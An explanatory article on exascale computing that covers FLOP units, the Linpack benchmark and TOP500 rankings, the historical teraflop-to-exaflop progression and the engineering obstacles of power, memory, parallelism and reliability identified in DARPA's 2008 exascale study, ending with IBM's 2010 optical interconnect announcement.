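# Exascale computing: the thousandfold jump from petaflop to exaflop and what it means for AI forecasts

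## What is an exaflop, and how large is a thousandfold jump?

An exaflop is a computing speed of 10^18 (a billion billion) arithmetic operations a second, and exascale computing means computing at that speed or above. In December 2010 IBM presented chips that communicate by light as a step towards an exaflop supercomputer. Such a machine would be about a thousand times faster than the fastest of the day, according to *IBM's breakthrough chip technology lights the path to exascale computing* (2010), and people then hoped to have one in roughly eight years. Commentators went on to infer from that thousandfold jump when machines would match the human brain.

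How much the thousandfold jump matters depends first on which operations are counted and which program the computer is running.

### Operations and speeds

A floating-point number consists of significant digits and an exponent, as in 6.02 × 10^23, so one format can represent both very large and very small quantities. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two such numbers. Some conventions count harder operations as more than one FLOP. Netlib's *Terms*, a lecture slide from an archive of numerical software, counts a division or a square root as four operations and a logarithm as eight.

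FLOP measures how much computation a job takes, such as a climate simulation or the training of an AI model, and FLOP/s measures how fast a computer runs. The difference is like that between miles and miles per hour. Writers often confuse the two, partly because "FLOPS" can be the plural of FLOP or an abbreviation of FLOP/s. A slower machine would do the same amount of computation for the same job but take longer.

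The prefixes increase by factors of a thousand: mega (10^6), giga (10^9), tera (10^12), peta (10^15), exa (10^18), zetta (10^21). Adding "flop" to a prefix gives a unit of speed, so a petaflop is 10^15 FLOP/s, though many sources write it as "petaflop/s". The CDC 6600, the world's fastest computer in 1964, could deliver 3 megaflops, according to TechTarget's *floating-point operations per second (FLOPS)*.

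Any figure in flops should also specify the precision, which is the number of bits the computer uses to store each number, but press reports often leave it out. The supercomputer rankings count operations on 64-bit numbers, which carry about sixteen significant decimal digits. Scientific codes mostly need that many because rounding errors can accumulate over a long calculation. AI training can use 16 or 8 bits, and most modern chips process short numbers much faster than long ones. Two "exaflop" machines may therefore be very different in size if one of the figures refers to short numbers.

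### How Linpack measures a speed

By common consent, TOP500 decides when a machine has reached an exaflop. The project has ranked the world's 500 fastest computers since 1993. It started as a one-time exercise for a small conference in Mannheim, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). A second list later in 1993 proved so useful for comparison that the organisers carried on, and they have published a new edition every June and November since.

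The ranking is based on a test called Linpack, whose current version is High Performance Linpack, or HPL. Linpack was originally a package of programs for solving equations. Its 1979 manual had an appendix listing how long 23 computers took to solve a problem with 100 equations, so that users could estimate how long their own problems would take. Jack Dongarra, who introduced the benchmark, kept adding computers to the list, "more as a hobby than anything else", according to TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

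The machine has to solve n linear equations in n unknowns. The system is dense, which means that practically every unknown appears in every equation, so the computer must hold n^2 coefficients in memory. A pseudorandom number generator supplies the coefficients. The test measures how long the machine takes to find the solution, which is checked to make sure it is accurate enough but has no other use.

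The method is the one that schools teach for two equations, on an enormous scale. The program takes one equation and subtracts a suitable multiple of it from each of the others, so that the first unknown drops out of them. That leaves n − 1 equations in n − 1 unknowns. It does the same again, and again, until one equation in one unknown remains, and then it works backwards, filling in the values. Along the way it reorders the equations so as not to divide by very small numbers, which would magnify rounding errors (numerical analysts call this partial pivoting). When k unknowns remain, a round of elimination costs about one multiplication and one subtraction for each of k^2 coefficients, or 2k^2 operations. Adding up the rounds gives

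2 × (1^2 + 2^2 + … + n^2) ≈ (2/3) n^3.

Working backwards takes only about n^2 operations, which is negligible when n is in the millions. So the total is known in advance, and dividing it by the running time gives a speed in FLOP/s.

Some methods of multiplying large matrices, such as Strassen's, need fewer operations. Because the count is fixed, a program that used one would finish sooner and be credited with operations it never performed. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* therefore rules out such methods. It also rules out solving the equations at low precision and then refining the answer, and using integers to emulate 64-bit arithmetic in software.

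Sites may choose their own n. TOP500 recommends the largest problem that fits, filling about 80% of memory, because on small problems the machine spends too much of its time passing messages. LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads the current ranking, used n = 37,647,359, according to Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who compile the list. The matrix then has 1.4 × 10^15 coefficients, which at eight bytes each fill 11.3 petabytes, or 11.3 million gigabytes. The formula gives 3.56 × 10^22 FLOP, which takes about four and a half hours at LineShine's speed of 2.198 exaflops. The first teraflop machine, from 1997, would have needed more than a thousand years for the same calculation, and it had far too little memory to hold the problem.

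Linpack gives flattering results because its problem is very regular and keeps the arithmetic units busier than many real programs do. TOP500 says in its description of the benchmark that the result does not reflect the overall performance of a system, "as no single number ever can". But the same type of calculation, under nearly the same rules, has been used to rank every leading machine since 1993. Without that continuity, comparing a teraflop with an exaflop would mean very little.

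### Peak speed and sustained speed

Every machine on the TOP500 list has two speeds, peak and sustained. The peak speed is calculated by assuming that every arithmetic unit is busy in every clock cycle. No program can exceed it, so TOP500 compares it to a "speed of light" for the computer. The sustained speed is what the machine achieves on an actual program, in this case Linpack.

A machine's peak speed can be calculated from its processor count, clock speed and operations per cycle. ASCI Red, the teraflop machine of 1997, had 7,264 processors that each ran at 200 million cycles a second. At one operation per cycle, that gives 1.453 × 10^12 operations a second, which matches the 1,453 gigaflops in TOP500's entry for the machine. LineShine has 13,789,440 cores (the independent processing units on its chips) running at 1.55 billion cycles a second, and its published peak of 2.736 exaflops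 implies 128 operations per core per cycle. Clock speed increased less than eightfold between the two machines. Nearly all of the remaining increase, a factor of about 240,000, came from performing more operations at once.

TOP500 ranks machines by sustained Linpack speed and uses peak speed only to break ties. Frontier, the first exaflop machine on the list, had a peak of 1.6 exaflops at its debut and a Linpack result of 1.102, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2022). The gap is wider for the American machine Aurora, which has a peak of almost two exaflops but sustains barely more than one. Counting peak speeds instead of Linpack results therefore gives an earlier date for reaching an exaflop and credits the same machine with up to twice the speed.

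### Forms of the same jump

An exaflop is a thousand times as fast as a petaflop, a difference of three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). This is nearly ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024. Doublings are more useful for forecasting because computing speed has tended to grow by a roughly constant percentage each year, so the whole jump should take about ten times as long as one doubling.

A job that occupies a petaflop machine for 1,000 days, or two years and nine months, takes an exaflop machine one day. This assumes the job scales perfectly, meaning it splits evenly across far more arithmetic units and none of them ever sits idle waiting for data. Real jobs fall short of this by varying amounts.

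As an amount of computation, a day at one exaflop comes to

10^18 FLOP/s × 86,400 s = 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP.

A petaflop machine does 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Comparing a supercomputer's speed with an AI model's training compute requires this kind of conversion, because speed is a rate and training compute is a total. For example, 10^24 FLOP would take between eleven and twelve days at a sustained exaflop.

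A thousandfold increase in speed does not necessarily let a machine solve a problem a thousand times as large. In Linpack, the test that defines the exaflop milestone, the work of solving a system with n unknowns grows as n^3. A machine that is a thousand times faster can therefore solve a system with only ten times as many unknowns in the same time, and it needs a hundred times the memory to do so. Being a thousand times faster is thus different from being a thousand times more capable, and whether the gain is big or modest depends on what the user wants.

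### From teraflop to petaflop to exaflop

Supercomputers have made the thousandfold jump twice since the TOP500 began. Intel's ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories, was the first teraflop machine on the list (TOP500, *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*). The first petaflop machine was Roadrunner, which IBM built for Los Alamos National Laboratory (TOP500, 2008). TOP500 (2022) called Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, "the first true exascale machine".

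| Machine | List | Linpack speed | Gain on the machine above | Time taken | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | June 1997 | 1.068 teraflops | – | – | – |
| Roadrunner | June 2008 | 1.026 petaflops | 961 times | 11 years | 13.3 months |
| Frontier | June 2022 | 1.102 exaflops | 1,074 times | 14 years | 16.7 months |

The doubling time is the elapsed time divided by the number of doublings. From ASCI Red to Roadrunner, the top speed grew by a factor of 961, which is 9.91 doublings in 132 months, or one every 13.3 months. From Roadrunner to Frontier, it doubled 10.07 times in 168 months, or once every 16.7 months. The top speed rose by about 87% a year over the first period and about 65% a year over the second.

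These averages depend slightly on which dates are used as endpoints. ASCI Red first passed a teraflop in December 1996, half a year before it topped the list, according to *World's first teraflop supercomputer decommissioned* (2006). Counting from that date lengthens the first period's doubling time to nearly 14 months. Roadrunner's date is more precise. It passed a petaflop at 3:30 a.m. on 26 May 2008, according to OSTI's *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier*, and appeared on the list three weeks later.

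Frontier's claim to be first is the least certain of the three. insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) reported that, by many accounts, China already had two exascale systems running by then, one of them for more than a year. Neither had entered the TOP500, which can rank only the results it receives. If a Chinese machine did sustain an exaflop in the spring of 2021, the second stretch lasted about 13 years and its doubling time falls to 16 months or slightly less. The difference between the two stretches would be smaller but would remain, so the slowdown looks real.

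The 2010 hope of an exaflop by the end of 2018 was slightly more optimistic than the existing trend. It would have required performance to double every 12.7 months from Roadrunner onwards, compared with every 13.3 months in the previous decade. At the old pace, the exaflop would have arrived around the middle of 2019. By the TOP500's dating, it arrived three and a half years later than hoped because growth slowed.

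Growth has slowed further since then. LineShine's 2.198 exaflops in June 2026 is almost exactly twice Frontier's speed in June 2022, so the top speed on the list took four years to double, about three times as long as it used to. This comparison calls for some caution, because the record jumps when a government finishes a large machine, and four years is a short period to average over.

### The ranking in November 2026

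TOP500 (2026) published the 68th edition of its list on 16 November 2026. Five machines reach an exaflop on Linpack, at the same speeds as in June. The peak speeds come from the June list (TOP500, 2026), and the last column is the ratio of the two.

| Rank | Machine | Country | Linpack (exaflops) | Peak (exaflops) | Linpack as share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | China | 2.198 | 2.736 | 80% |
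| 2 | El Capitan | United States | 1.809 | 2.821 | 64% |
| 3 | Frontier | United States | 1.353 | 2.056 | 66% |
| 4 | Aurora | United States | 1.012 | 1.980 | 51% |
| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.000 | 1.226 | 82% |

El Capitan would still rank first by theoretical peak speed. LineShine leads because it achieves a larger share of its peak on the Linpack benchmark, though TOP500 warns that it calculates peaks from advertised clock rates, so the percentages are somewhat unreliable for chips that can run faster. Frontier's Linpack result has risen 23% since its debut, when its engineers were still integrating and testing it.

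The sixth-fastest machine, the Italian energy company Eni's HPC7, is well behind the top five at 571.5 petaflops, a little over half an exaflop. The whole list adds up to 19.57 exaflops, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, so the five exaflop machines supply about 38% of the total and the top ten about half. Even the slowest machine on the November list runs at 2.857 petaflops, nearly three times the speed that made Roadrunner the fastest computer in the world.

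The top ten machines all kept their places between June and November, and ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) notes that none of them improved its result. Only 27 machines on the list, or 5.4%, are new, the lowest number in its history by a wide margin. The largest newcomer, a South Korean system, entered in twelfth place at 342.6 petaflops. The combined speed of all 500 machines grew by 4.4% in the half-year, a rate at which it would take about eight years to double. New hardware is going to AI data centres, most of which never submit a Linpack result, and TOP500 does not attribute the slow growth to a stall in chip technology.

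## What stood in the way of an exaflop machine, and how was it overcome?

In 2007, a year before Roadrunner passed a petaflop, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) asked Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame what it would take to build an exaflop machine. The agency wanted one by 2015, in about half the time it had taken to go from teraflop to petaflop. Kogge's panel of specialists from universities, chip companies and government laboratories concluded in a report dated 28 September 2008 that existing trends in technology would not be enough. The four obstacles they named were power, memory, the number of operations that would have to run at once, and hardware failures. Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale* quotes them as calling energy the "single most difficult and pervasive challenge".

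Kogge (2011) retold the study for a wider audience of engineers in *The Tops in Flops*. He wrote that an exaflop machine of the kind DARPA wanted might not be possible "anytime in the foreseeable future". Frontier passed one exaflop eleven years later, in 2022.

### An energy budget of 20 picojoules

DARPA wanted the machine to fit into 500 server racks and draw no more than 20 megawatts. The power limit was based on cost. In 2008 one definition of a supercomputer was whatever $100 million would buy, according to the architecture paper *Frontier* (2023). Over a five-year service life, that comes to $20 million a year. The US Department of Energy, which owns the largest American supercomputers, estimates that each megawatt costs about $1 million a year. Above 20 megawatts, electricity would cost more than the computer.

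A watt is one joule a second, so dividing the power by the speed gives the energy available for each operation:

20 × 10^6 J/s ÷ 10^18 FLOP/s = 20 × 10^-12 J per FLOP.

Kogge and Resnick (2013), in *Yearly Update*, express DARPA's goal as a budget of 20 picojoules (pJ) per FLOP, where a picojoule is 10^-12 joules. The unit is convenient because, at an exaflop, each picojoule per FLOP adds one megawatt of power.

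The machines of the day used far more energy per operation than this. Engineers in Illinois were building a supercomputer called Blue Waters, which Kogge expected to draw 15 megawatts for 10 petaflops. That is 1,500 pJ per FLOP, or 75 times the budget. A hundred such machines would have reached an exaflop and needed 1.5 gigawatts, about the output of a good-sized nuclear power station.

### Why moving a number costs more than multiplying it

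When the panel met, the circuitry for a single operation used about 70 pJ, according to Kogge. That alone was more than three times the budget, but he expected engineers to cut it to 5 to 10 pJ within a decade. The bigger problem was moving numbers to the circuitry and back. An addition or multiplication takes in two 64-bit numbers and produces a third, so almost 200 bits must move for every operation, often several times. Counting that traffic, the panel thought a conventional design could get down to 1,000 to 10,000 pJ per FLOP by 2015. At that rate, an exaflop machine would draw 1 to 10 gigawatts.

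To send a bit, a chip charges or discharges a wire, which takes energy proportional to the wire's capacitance times the square of the voltage. A longer wire has more capacitance. Smaller transistors reduce the energy an arithmetic unit uses, but they do not shorten the distance to a memory chip on the other side of the circuit board.

In the lecture slides *Hardware Evolution Trends of Extreme Scale Computing*, Kogge (2011) estimated how much energy it would take to read data from different places in a 2015 exaflop machine. He assumed 10 pJ for the arithmetic. In the table below, a cache is a small, fast memory on the processor chip that keeps copies of data the processor is likely to need again.

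| Where the data is | Energy per read (pJ) | Compared with one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest cache | 39 | 4 times |
| Larger caches on the same chip | 385 | 39 times |
| Memory attached to the chip | 1,380 | 138 times |
| Memory elsewhere in the machine | 13,819 | 1,382 times |

He then calculated how much energy Linpack uses. His example updates 352 coefficients with one multiplication and one subtraction each, or 704 FLOP in total. The processor makes eight reads from remote memory, which use 110,552 pJ, and 88 reads from its own memory, which each bring in four neighbouring coefficients and together use 121,400 pJ. Writing the results back to memory takes 78,380 pJ. The 616 exchanges with the nearest cache are by far the most numerous but add only about 24,300 pJ. The total is 334,656 pJ, or 475 pJ per FLOP, compared with 10 pJ per FLOP for the arithmetic itself.

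Programmers can do much better than this by reusing each number while it is near the processor. A program that multiplies two square blocks of b × b numbers performs about 2b^3 FLOP but has to move only 3b^2 numbers, two blocks in and one out. That is about 2b/3 operations per number moved, or 200 when b = 300. Practical Linpack programs work in blocks for this reason, so Kogge's 475 pJ is well above the minimum for Linpack. Many scientific programs have no such blocks.

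### Dally's paper design

Once the panel saw how far conventional machines would overshoot, its members started over. Bill Dally, then at Stanford and later chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, worked out a design largely on his own, using chips that ran at 0.5 volts instead of about 1 volt. Since energy depends on the square of the voltage, halving the voltage cuts the energy to a quarter, but it also makes circuits slower and more prone to temporary errors.

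Each of Dally's chips had 742 simple cores running at 1.5 billion cycles a second, with four arithmetic units per core and 16 memory chips attached directly to the processor. The speeds multiply up as follows:

- one chip: 742 × 4 × 1.5 × 10^9 = 4.45 teraflops
- one rack of 384 chips: 1.71 petaflops
- 583 racks: 1 exaflop, at peak speed.

The machine would have had 166 million cores and 3.6 petabytes of memory. It would have needed slightly more than the 500 racks allowed and drawn 67 megawatts, far above the power limit.

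Even the 67-megawatt estimate relied on optimistic assumptions. Dally assumed that only one memory fetch in twelve would go to the chips attached to the processor, and only one in forty to memory on another module. Kogge wrote that real programs fetch from distant memory more often, and a later study put the power at "more like 500 MW". Kogge's own Linpack calculation of 475 pJ per FLOP gives a similar figure, 475 megawatts at an exaflop.

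Other estimates from the period vary widely. The panel's designs ranged from 68 to 155 megawatts per exaflop, according to the architecture paper *Frontier*. Al Geist, chief technology officer of the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs Frontier, recalls a figure of more than 600 megawatts for a machine built from 2008 parts. The estimates differ because they are based on different generations of chips and different amounts of data traffic. All are more than three times the target.

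### How Frontier met the power target

Frontier ran Linpack at 1.1 exaflops on 21.1 megawatts in 2022, which is 19 pJ per FLOP. Its total power slightly exceeded 20 megawatts, but it used less than 20 megawatts per exaflop. DARPA had set its goal for peak speed, so meeting it at sustained speed was somewhat harder. Frontier was also the first machine to top the TOP500 and the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency, on the same day.

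The table below shows the calculated energy per FLOP for some earlier machines and designs. The figures for ASCI Red come from Kogge. Those for Summit, Frontier's predecessor at Oak Ridge, come from *Frontier vs the Exascale Report* (Kogge and Dally, 2022), a conference talk in which the two men assessed their own study.

| Machine or design | Year | Power (MW) | Speed | pJ per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
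| ASCI Red | 1997 | 0.8 | 1.8 teraflops (peak) | 444,000 |
| Blue Waters, as planned | 2011 | 15 | 10 petaflops | 1,500 |
| Dally's paper design | for 2015 | 67 | 1 exaflop (peak) | 67 |
| Summit | 2018 | 9.8 | 0.14 exaflops | 68 |
| Frontier | 2022 | 21.1 | 1.1 exaflops | 19 |

Most of the energy saving came from graphics processors, or GPUs, which engineers originally designed to draw images for games. An ordinary processor core spends much of its energy fetching instructions, predicting which ones will come next, and putting them in an efficient order. A GPU issues one instruction to a whole row of arithmetic units, which all carry it out on different numbers, so it uses less energy on instruction handling for each calculation. GPUs supply more than 99% of Frontier's operations.

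Kogge's panel knew about GPUs but did not seriously pursue them. Kogge and Dally list machines that mix processors and GPUs first among the things they missed. The panel was right that an exaflop machine would need huge numbers of simple arithmetic units, but it gave each core only four of them, while Frontier arranges them in much wider rows. Voltages had also stopped falling, so engineers could not count on the saving Dally's design needed.

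The Department of Energy paid for part of the work, spending more than $300 million over eight years on research at six companies, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility. One was the chip maker AMD, which supplied Frontier's processors. AMD's own account, *A Research Retrospective on the AMD Exascale Computing Journey* (Loh, Schulte and colleagues, 2023), describes how its engineers redesigned the GPU for computing alone by removing the circuits that only graphics needed. AMD now sells a separate line of GPUs for scientific computing and machine learning based on the same principle.

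Cooling also improved more than the panel expected. Dally had allowed 120 kilowatts per cabinet. Frontier's cabinets take up more than twice the floor space, and water can remove up to 400 kilowatts of heat from each. Individual chips can give off 500 watts, which the panel had not thought practical. As a result, Frontier needs only 74 compute cabinets instead of 583 racks.

### Memory close to the processor, but not much of it

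Of the forecasts by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, the one about memory has held up best. Supercomputer designers traditionally hoped for one byte of memory for each FLOP/s of speed, which at an exaflop means an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes. JASON's *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013) estimated that this much memory would cost $5 billion at the prices of the time and still about $1 billion in 2020. The Department of Energy typically spent $100 million to $200 million on an entire machine. JASON thought 50 petabytes more realistic. In 2011 the department had asked industry for 128 petabytes, including slower memory that keeps its contents without power.

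Frontier has about 10 petabytes of memory. Each of its 9,408 nodes (a node is a self-contained computer with its own processors and memory) has 512 gigabytes of fast memory on the GPUs and as much ordinary memory for the central processor. The total is roughly three times what Dally's design had, less than a tenth of the department's target, and about one byte for every hundred FLOP/s. Including the nodes' flash drives, which hold about 33 petabytes, would bring it to only a third of the target.

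Most of the shortfall was due to cost. Memory accounts for more than a quarter of Frontier's cost and storage for roughly another 15%, according to the architecture paper *Frontier*. The panel had wanted a thousandfold increase in memory and storage as well as in arithmetic, and had deliberately ignored the cost. The department could not ignore it, so it dropped that requirement and judged the machine by how much faster it ran a chosen set of scientific programs.

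Frontier did better on the speed of its memory. Its GPUs use high-bandwidth memory, in which memory chips are stacked on top of one another and linked by vertical connections through the stack. The stacks sit in the same package as the GPU, a few millimetres from the circuits that need the data, and small silicon bridges join the two. Each node can read 13 terabytes a second from this memory, 64 times as much as from the ordinary memory beside its central processor.

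Even that bandwidth is low compared with the speed of the arithmetic. It totals 1.23 × 10^17 bytes a second across the machine, and a 64-bit number takes up eight bytes. Frontier can therefore fetch only one number from memory for about every 70 operations at its Linpack speed. A program must work on blocks of at least 105 × 105 numbers to sustain that speed, according to the formula for blocks above.

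#### The designs that AMD gave up

AMD's engineers needed several attempts to find a workable way to bring memory and processors together. In 2012 they proposed a single package with a central processor on top of three layers of GPU and stacks of memory around them. The design also included optical links and, outside the package, slower permanent memory with small processors built in. Each package would have delivered 12 teraflops, so an exaflop would have required more than 83,000 of them running perfectly, and probably over 100,000 in practice. A 20-megawatt limit left about 200 watts for each.

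In 2014 the engineers moved the memory on top of the GPUs, where sixteen layers would have trapped the heat. They also dropped the non-volatile memory. Programmers at the Department of Energy had tried to choose which data to keep in the fast memory, but they often chose badly because the data a program used most was often already in a cache. By 2016 the plan was to stack eight layers of memory on a GPU, and to put the GPU on another layer of active silicon, but Loh and colleagues say no one could have manufactured this commercially in time. The 2018 version used a larger package and laid the GPUs and memory side by side.

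Frontier's node was developed from that last design. It has one central processor and four GPU packages, each with two GPU chips and eight stacks of memory. Putting the central processor in its own package gave the GPUs more room and let customers choose how many GPUs to buy for each processor. The engineers had expected to use a 10-nanometre manufacturing process by 2019 or 2020, and Frontier's GPUs use a finer 6-nanometre one, so the chip-making forecast turned out better than the packaging forecast.

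Several ideas from 2012 were not ready in time. AMD's engineers still had no satisfactory way to combine a small, fast memory with a large, cheap one, because their schemes worked well on average but slowed down badly on some access patterns. Processing data inside the memory chips, which would avoid much of the data movement, was also not ready.

#### Fewer nodes, fewer cables

Dally's machine would have had almost 224,000 processor chips, each with its own connections to the network. Kogge and Dally now think this was a basic weakness of the design, because connecting so many endpoints required an enormous number of switches, and moving data used too much power. A Frontier node is more than forty times as fast as one of Dally's chips, so Frontier needs only about a twenty-fourth as many nodes as Dally's machine needed chips.

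The wiring follows a pattern called a dragonfly, which Dally's design had also used. Frontier's engineers divided the nodes into 74 groups of 128. Each switch links directly to every other switch in its group, and each group links directly to every other group, so a message needs at most three hops between switches. The network cards connect directly to the GPUs, and data can arrive in GPU memory without first passing through the central processor.

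A dragonfly network needs about half as many ports and cables as Summit's network, which gave all nodes full-speed connections to one another. But the links between groups can carry only 57% of the data that the nodes can send, and some messages take detours that use up part of this capacity. When every node sends data to every other, each network card achieves about 8 of a possible 25 gigabytes a second. The Department of Energy's 2011 target was 400 gigabytes a second per node, while the four cards in a Frontier node together provide 100 in each direction. Kogge and Dally call the growth in memory and network capacity since Roadrunner "miserable".

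### A billion operations at once

Until about 2004, chip makers could make processors faster without changing how people programmed them. When they halved the dimensions of a transistor, its capacitance also halved, and they could halve the voltage. The energy needed to switch a transistor is proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it fell to an eighth. Four times as many transistors could fit in the same area and run at twice the speed, while the chip drew the same power.

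This ended when voltages reached about 1 volt. Very small transistors leak current even when they are off, and lowering the voltage further made them unreliable. Clock speeds have stayed at a few billion cycles a second since then, so faster computers have had to do more operations at once. The panel assumed about a billion cycles a second, so reaching 10^18 operations a second would take a billion operations in every cycle.

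Geist, at the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, says that in 2009 large programs typically split their work fewer than 10,000 ways and the record was about 100,000. He says "no one really had any clue" how to split it a billion ways, or whether that was possible.

The panel got the number almost exactly right. Frontier has 37,632 GPU packages, each package has 220 compute units, and each unit runs 64 threads, or parallel streams of work:

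37,632 × 220 × 64 ≈ 530 million threads.

The architecture paper *Frontier* gives the total number of threads as "over 500,000", which must be a slip, since the factors it lists multiply to a thousand times that. Each thread can do two operations per cycle, so the machine can do 1.06 billion operations at once. At a billion cycles a second, that is just over an exaflop.

The work is still split a billion ways, but the panel did not foresee how little of that split programmers would have to manage by hand. They mainly divide a problem among Frontier's 75,264 GPU chips, which is fewer pieces than the largest program of 2009 had. Each chip applies one instruction to thousands of numbers, and compilers and the GPU's scheduling hardware distribute that work.

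Adapting software to GPUs took years. AMD and the national laboratories modified programming languages and libraries, and rewrote sample programs to test them. The machine works best when all its processors do similar work in step and then exchange results. It is less suited to programs made of many tasks of unequal length, each waiting for data from others. AMD developed methods for these programs that gave large gains on a single node, but Loh and colleagues say that spreading such tasks efficiently across many nodes still requires new hardware.

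### Failures every few hours

A machine with more parts breaks down more often. Programmers guard against this by checkpointing, which means copying the contents of memory to storage from time to time. After a failure, they restart the program from the last copy instead of from the beginning.

The panel projected that hardware faults would interrupt an exaflop machine every 24 minutes, or every four hours if engineers made the parts ten times as reliable. JASON's members also expected interruptions after tens of minutes without aggressive engineering. In the worst case, a machine would fail before it had finished saving its work, and a long calculation would never make progress. *Extreme Scale Computing Studies* (Richards and Campbell, 2010) reported that another DARPA study had concluded that the usual practice of checkpointing and restarting was a "non-starter" for such machines.

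In 2023 Frontier's failure rate was not much better than one every four hours, with memory and power supplies among the main causes. The architecture paper *Frontier* treats reliability as the only one of the four obstacles that the machine had not properly overcome, and expresses the hope of eventually reaching 8 to 12 hours between failures. Kogge and Dally, however, list reliability among the things they had worried about too much, writing that it was "not a show-stopper".

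The two verdicts are compatible because Frontier can save data quickly. Most programs save no more than 15% of the GPU memory in an hour, or about 776 terabytes on the full machine. Frontier's central file system can write that much in around three minutes. The flash drives inside the nodes can together write 39.5 terabytes a second, so they can do it in 20 seconds.

By a rough calculation, a program that saves its work to the file system every hour spends 5% of its time saving. If a failure comes every four hours and destroys half an hour of work on average, the program loses another 12.5%. If it saves to the local drives every 15 minutes instead, it spends about 2% of its time saving and loses about 3% to failures. These figures leave out the time needed to restart and assume that the saved copy survives, which it may not if it is on the broken node. But the lost time is bearable in either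 case, even for a program that occupies the whole machine.

Frontier also has far fewer parts than the panel imagined, because its chips are larger and it has less memory than the panel wanted. The smaller memory therefore accounts for part of Frontier's reliability, since there are fewer parts to fail.

### Why it took until 2022

The expected date for an exascale machine moved several times. Participants at a December 2009 workshop discussed how to build exascale computers by 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing*. By 2011 the department was asking companies for a machine in 2019 or 2020.

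| Who | When | Expected date | Frontier's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 2007 | 2015 | 7 years |
| Department of Energy workshop | 2009 | 2018 | 4 years |
| Department of Energy request to industry | 2011 | 2019–2020 | 2 to 3 years |
| JASON | 2013 | 2019–2023 | none |

JASON made the best forecast. It predicted that a machine with a peak speed of an exaflop would likely be possible within 20 megawatts in six to ten years, but that its memory would be too small and too slow. Both predictions came true. JASON had the advantage of writing later than the others, and it gave a range of years while the others gave a single date.

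Kogge and Dally attribute the first part of the delay to technology. Dally's design assumed 2013 chips, which were not good enough because the machine would have had too many endpoints and lost too much energy between them. By their account, an exaflop machine by 2015 was never realistic within DARPA's limits.

Summit, in 2018, used 68 pJ per FLOP, almost the same as Dally's design. Kogge and Dally point out that a machine 6.7 times as large would have sustained about an exaflop on 67 megawatts. It "could have been" the first exascale computer, meeting the 2018 target date four years before an exascale machine was actually built.

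Nobody built it, probably because of the price. At $1 million per megawatt each year, electricity would have cost $67 million a year, or $335 million over five years, on top of the price of nearly seven Summits. The department had capped the whole purchase in Frontier's generation at $400 million to $600 million. There was also no great hurry, since JASON's members had found no national security need for an exaflop by 2020 and had advised the department to invest in better-balanced machines instead of aiming for a date. The department signed the contract for Frontier in May 2019 and waited for chips that needed less than a third of the energy.

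An exaflop machine was therefore possible in 2018 for a buyer willing to pay for 67 megawatts, but a buyer who insisted on about 20 megawatts had to wait until 2022. Forecasters who extrapolated the speed of the top machine were implicitly predicting budgets as well as improvements in chips.

### The power that a zettaflop would need

The next thousandfold step is a zettaflop, or 10^21 FLOP/s. At that speed, each picojoule per FLOP costs a gigawatt. A machine as efficient as Frontier was in 2022 would draw

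21.1 MW ÷ 1.1 × 1,000 ≈ 19 gigawatts.

By the department's rule of thumb, the electricity would cost about $19 billion a year. To stay within DARPA's original 20 megawatts, engineers would have to cut energy use to 0.02 pJ per FLOP. Frontier uses nearly a thousand times that much.

Kogge and Dally see no way to reach a zettaflop with 64-bit arithmetic, and consider one on Linpack by 2036 infeasible. They put the energy of a 64-bit operation at about 10 pJ in 2022, excluding data movement, and think it might fall to 2 or 3 pJ. Even then, the arithmetic units alone would draw 2 to 3 gigawatts. Transistors may still shrink by a factor of three or so, but the wires between them probably will not shrink much, and stacking chips saves space without saving much energy. They suggest looking instead for thousandfold gains on particular applications, through specialised chips and numbers with fewer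 bits.

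## What could optical interconnects contribute?

Kogge estimated that an exaflop machine would spend far more energy moving numbers than adding and multiplying them, and that the energy needed to move them would rise with distance. An interconnect is the set of links that carry data between chips, boards and racks. An optical interconnect carries the data as light, which engineers had good reason to try because light loses very little energy in a glass fibre.

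### What IBM announced in December 2010

On 1 December 2010 IBM presented a way to make optical and electrical devices side by side in the same layer of silicon. It called the technology CMOS Integrated Silicon Nanophotonics, after CMOS, the standard process for making transistors. Manufacturers had previously assembled optical transceivers, which send and receive light signals, from several parts, some made of expensive compound semiconductors. IBM's method added only a few steps to an ordinary production line, according to *IBM's breakthrough chip technology lights the path to exascale computing*.

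The announcement's headline figure was a more than tenfold improvement in integration density, a measure of area. The accompanying slides, *CMOS Integrated Silicon Nanophotonics* (Green, Assefa and colleagues, 2010), list one channel (a transmitter and a receiver) at 0.5 square millimetres, compared with 6 for competing designs. Fifty of IBM's channels, at 20 gigabits a second each, would carry a terabit a second and fit on 25 square millimetres of chip.

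IBM wanted to use optical links in an exaflop machine by 2020. Its research vice president, T.C. Chen, said only that the work brought such a machine "one step closer". The abstract of *CMOS Integrated Nanophotonics* (Assefa, Green and colleagues, March 2011), by the same team, described the contribution as low-power links that connect "racks, modules, and chips".

The press exaggerated IBM's claim. The trade magazine CIO wrote that pulses of light "could boost the performance of supercomputers by more than a thousand times", and Slashdot's *IBM Discovery May Lead To Exascale Supercomputers* repeated the sentence to a larger audience. IBM had used the factor of a thousand for the whole future machine, including its processors, memory and software, and had not attributed it to the links. The factor was also rounded up, since CIO put the fastest computers of the day at about 2 petaflops and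 an exaflop is 500 times that.

Network Computing's *IBM Applies Evolutionary Approach To Revolutionary Chip* (2010) went further and reported that IBM would deliver an "exascale chip" within five years. In 2022, each of Frontier's GPU packages sustained about 29 teraflops on Linpack, so an exaflop would require about 34,000 of them.

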